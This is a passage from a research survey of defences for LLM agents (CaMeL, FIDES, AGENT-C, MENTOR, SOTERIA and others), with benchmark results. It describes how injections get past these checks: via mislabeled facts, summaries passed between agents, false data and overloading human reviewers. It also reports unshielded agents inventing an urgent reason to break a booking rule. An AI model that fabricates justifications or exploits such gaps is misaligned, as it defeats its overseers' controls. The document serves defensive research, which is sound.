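FIDES completed some of the tasks that the ordinary agent had failed because of the checks, except in Travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the Travel tasks. Many of the failed Banking tasks would still fail with any model, because the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file and the policy forbids payments based on untrusted text.

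*SPA* (2026) reports a smaller security improvement and a larger drop in completed tasks. Its agent makes a plan first, and only four of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded without information-flow checks. Adding the checks stopped those four but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%.

#### Leaks through decisions

An agent can also reveal a secret through its actions. If the assistant replies to the supplier only when the company has enough money to pay, the reply reveals something about the company's balance even if it contains no figures. Costa and colleagues chose not to cover such leaks, because covering them would mean forbidding most public actions after the agent had read anything secret.

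CaMeL tries to track leaks through a program's control flow, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows gaps. CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a secret leads the program to change it, but not when a secret leads the program to leave it alone, even though the unchanged value reveals just as much.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that, in any program written in it, secret data can affect public results only through whether the program finishes. They proved the same of untrusted data and trusted results. A computer has checked the proofs, which cover the software that runs the agent. In AgentDojo's Banking setting, attacks on their agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

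### Rules about the order of actions

Many company rules concern the order in which actions happen, such as checking a customer's identity before opening their purchase record. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AGENT-C, which enforces such rules while the model is writing a tool call. It adds the proposed call to the list of earlier calls and checks the result against the rules with a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold. If the call would break a rule, AGENT-C makes the model try again. With open models it can go back to a single argument in the call, but with closed models it has to request a new call.

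The email assistant's rule would require the record to contain an approval for the specific document and recipient before any call that sends a document to an outside address. AGENT-C can query the tools' state directly, so it would read the record itself rather than the email's description of it.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds advice about what to do next, since an agent told only that its call was blocked may keep repeating it. Language models translate a company manual into temporal logic and into conditions on the arguments of tool calls. As in Alshiekh and colleagues' work, an algorithm then solves a game to find which calls are unsafe, and also which would bring the task closer to completion. In one example, an agent must check the distance before booking a trip, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy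 seat is left. Without the shield, agents often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR instead takes the reason from the user's request and suggests an economy booking.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan before the agent acts. The model writes the plan in a simple programming language, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, tries to prove that every tool receives valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a flight reservation without checking whether the passenger has already flown. The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor also checks each tool call as it happens.

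The table shows how often agents broke no rules and how often they also completed the task. The benchmarks simulate customer service for airlines and shops, except for Toolathlon, which has long tasks involving files and documents.

| System and model | Benchmark | Runs or tasks without a violation, before / after | Tasks completed within the rules, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ-bench | 77.4% / 100% | 71.8% / 75.2% |
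| AGENT-C, GPT-5 | τ-bench | 83.7% / 100% | 66.1% / 70.6% |
| SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Airline | 82.0% / 100% | 52.0% / 88.0% |
| SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Retail | 87.7% / 100% | 46.5% / 90.4% |
| SOTERIA, Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 55.8% / 100% | 11.6% / 18.6% |

Enforcement helped the agents complete more tasks here, while information-flow control made them complete fewer. One reason is that the last column counts a finished task as a failure if the agent broke a rule. When all finished tasks are counted, SOTERIA reduced Opus 4.6's score on Toolathlon from 30.2% to 18.6%. Another reason is that the customer service rules, unlike a rule against acting on untrusted text, describe how to do the job properly, so a blocked call often points the agent towards the right next step.

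MENTOR's main measure is stricter, because a task counts only if the agent completes it correctly in all five runs. The shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks, but it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's retail score only from 23% to 26%. The small open model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 76% on a set of banking tasks.

None of these figures measures resistance to injection, but Kamath and colleagues tested customers who lied or pressed the agent to break its rules. AGENT-C prevented all harm in these tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it caused harm in over 20% of retail cases. AGENT-C's checks don't depend on who persuaded the model, so they should also stop an injection that requests the same forbidden calls.

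A score of 100% also measures compliance only with the rules as He and colleagues formalised them, which may not match the original policy. Their monitor blocks any call that breaks a formal rule, so a perfect score shows only that the monitor works as intended. While auditing their results, they corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones.

### Where untrusted text gets back in

A shield's guarantee fails if the facts it checks come from a model that an attacker can mislead. MENTOR uses a language model, the labeler, to turn the user's request and the tools' written answers into facts. After a tool call that returns text, the labeler picks one label, such as "500 km or more", from a short list. An injection can't make the labeler invent a new action, but a wrong label may be enough for the attack to succeed. If the email assistant's shield had a labeler that read emails and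 chose between "approved" and "not approved", one wrong label would release the contract. A labeler is therefore safe only where its errors can't allow a forbidden action.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give a probabilistic safety guarantee for shields whose perception can be wrong. They use labelled examples to estimate ranges for the error rates, then calculate which true states are still possible. If the real error rates lie within those ranges, every action the shield allows has at least a stated probability of staying safe for a limited number of steps. This suits a camera that sometimes misreads a sign, but an attacker who chooses the text can push a labeler's error rate far above the rate on ordinary examples. If the error rate leaves the estimated range, the guarantee no longer applies.

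Untrusted text can also become trusted when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent summarised a database entry containing an injection and included the summary in its request to a second agent. The second agent's planning model treated the request as coming from its user and added a step that sent private data to the attacker. The researchers then gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

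Stored notes create the same problem over time. Wu and colleagues propose a defence, LoopHarness, that records how far to trust each note and raises that level only with a signed authorisation. It also records violations from earlier tasks. In their tests, attacks that exploit what an agent carries over between tasks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness, compared with at least 88.4% against the other defences. The agent still completed 96.9% of ordinary tasks with LoopHarness in place.

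Sometimes the user asks the agent to act on untrusted text. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that can leave part of a rule open until the agent has read more. If an email asks for a reply, for instance, the engine fills in the rule so that the agent may write only to the sender. But if the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a notice, the engine has to complete the rule from text that an attacker may have written. Such cases accounted for about 16% of the attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo despite the engine.

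### Attacks that stay within the rules

The other attacks that got past Sapien mostly used permitted actions. The analysis assumed that the attacker controlled the agent and could make it issue any call the policy allowed. Of the attacks that succeeded under this assumption, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of the content, which a fixed rule could not check. The shield would similarly let the email assistant falsely tell the supplier that the company had paid an invoice.

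*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measures attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. On AgentDojo, they succeeded 49.1% of the time against a GPT-5.2 agent with no added defence. CaMeL's separation of planning from reading reduced this to 25.0%, and its ordinary policies reduced it only to 23.1%. The program still ran as planned, but the quarantined model extracted the wrong values. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's decisions, was the only defence tested that stopped all of the attacks.

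Some rules can guard against false data by requiring a value to come from a particular source. SOTERIA can require a refund amount to come from an earlier reservation lookup, and the email assistant's rule could require the recipient's address to come from the customer database. Such a rule is only as reliable as the source it names. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also bases decisions on an action's history, since whether sending an email is harmful depends on what led to it.

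A rule against sharing "sensitive" documents is harder to enforce, because software can't decide what is sensitive without a definition. The designer can choose a stricter rule that software can check, such as a ban on sharing any document, or refer doubtful cases to a person. A person who receives too many requests may stop reading them carefully. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) hypothesizes that human approval helps only behind a fixed monitor, and suggests limiting the number of requests so that an attacker can't wear the reviewer down.

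### Adaptive attacks and unfinished work

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most of these defences only on fixed lists of attacks, a practice that earlier made filters and trained models look safer than they were. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which restricts tool calls, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AgentDojo. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used only one hand-written template, so a stronger search might succeed more often. Still, Progent also did well in Ma and colleagues' broader adaptive tests.

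Rewording an injection can't change what a correct shield allows. An adaptive attacker must therefore find a gap in the rule, false information that the shield accepts, or a harmful use of a permitted action. Progent has another weak point because a language model writes its policies.

Defences that rely on a plan made in advance do worst on tasks where the agent has to discover what to do along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. Under Costa and colleagues' broader definition, there are about 20. All 60 user tasks in AgentDyn require the agent to revise its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. CaMeL completed far fewer tasks there because it relies heavily on its initial plan. Progent's completion rate also fell sharply, because choosing the right permissions is harder when an agent has many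 tools.

Developers can recover some of this lost work by restricting only the dangerous tools. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems with several agents and found that assigning sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the loss, because the other agents can then read untrusted text more freely.

The email assistant has only one dangerous action, so its shield can let it read every message and send ordinary replies. The shield needs to check the record of approvals only when a document is about to leave the company. In the earlier example of a cautious and a hasty policy, ruling out leaks lowered the task completion rate by less than one percentage point.
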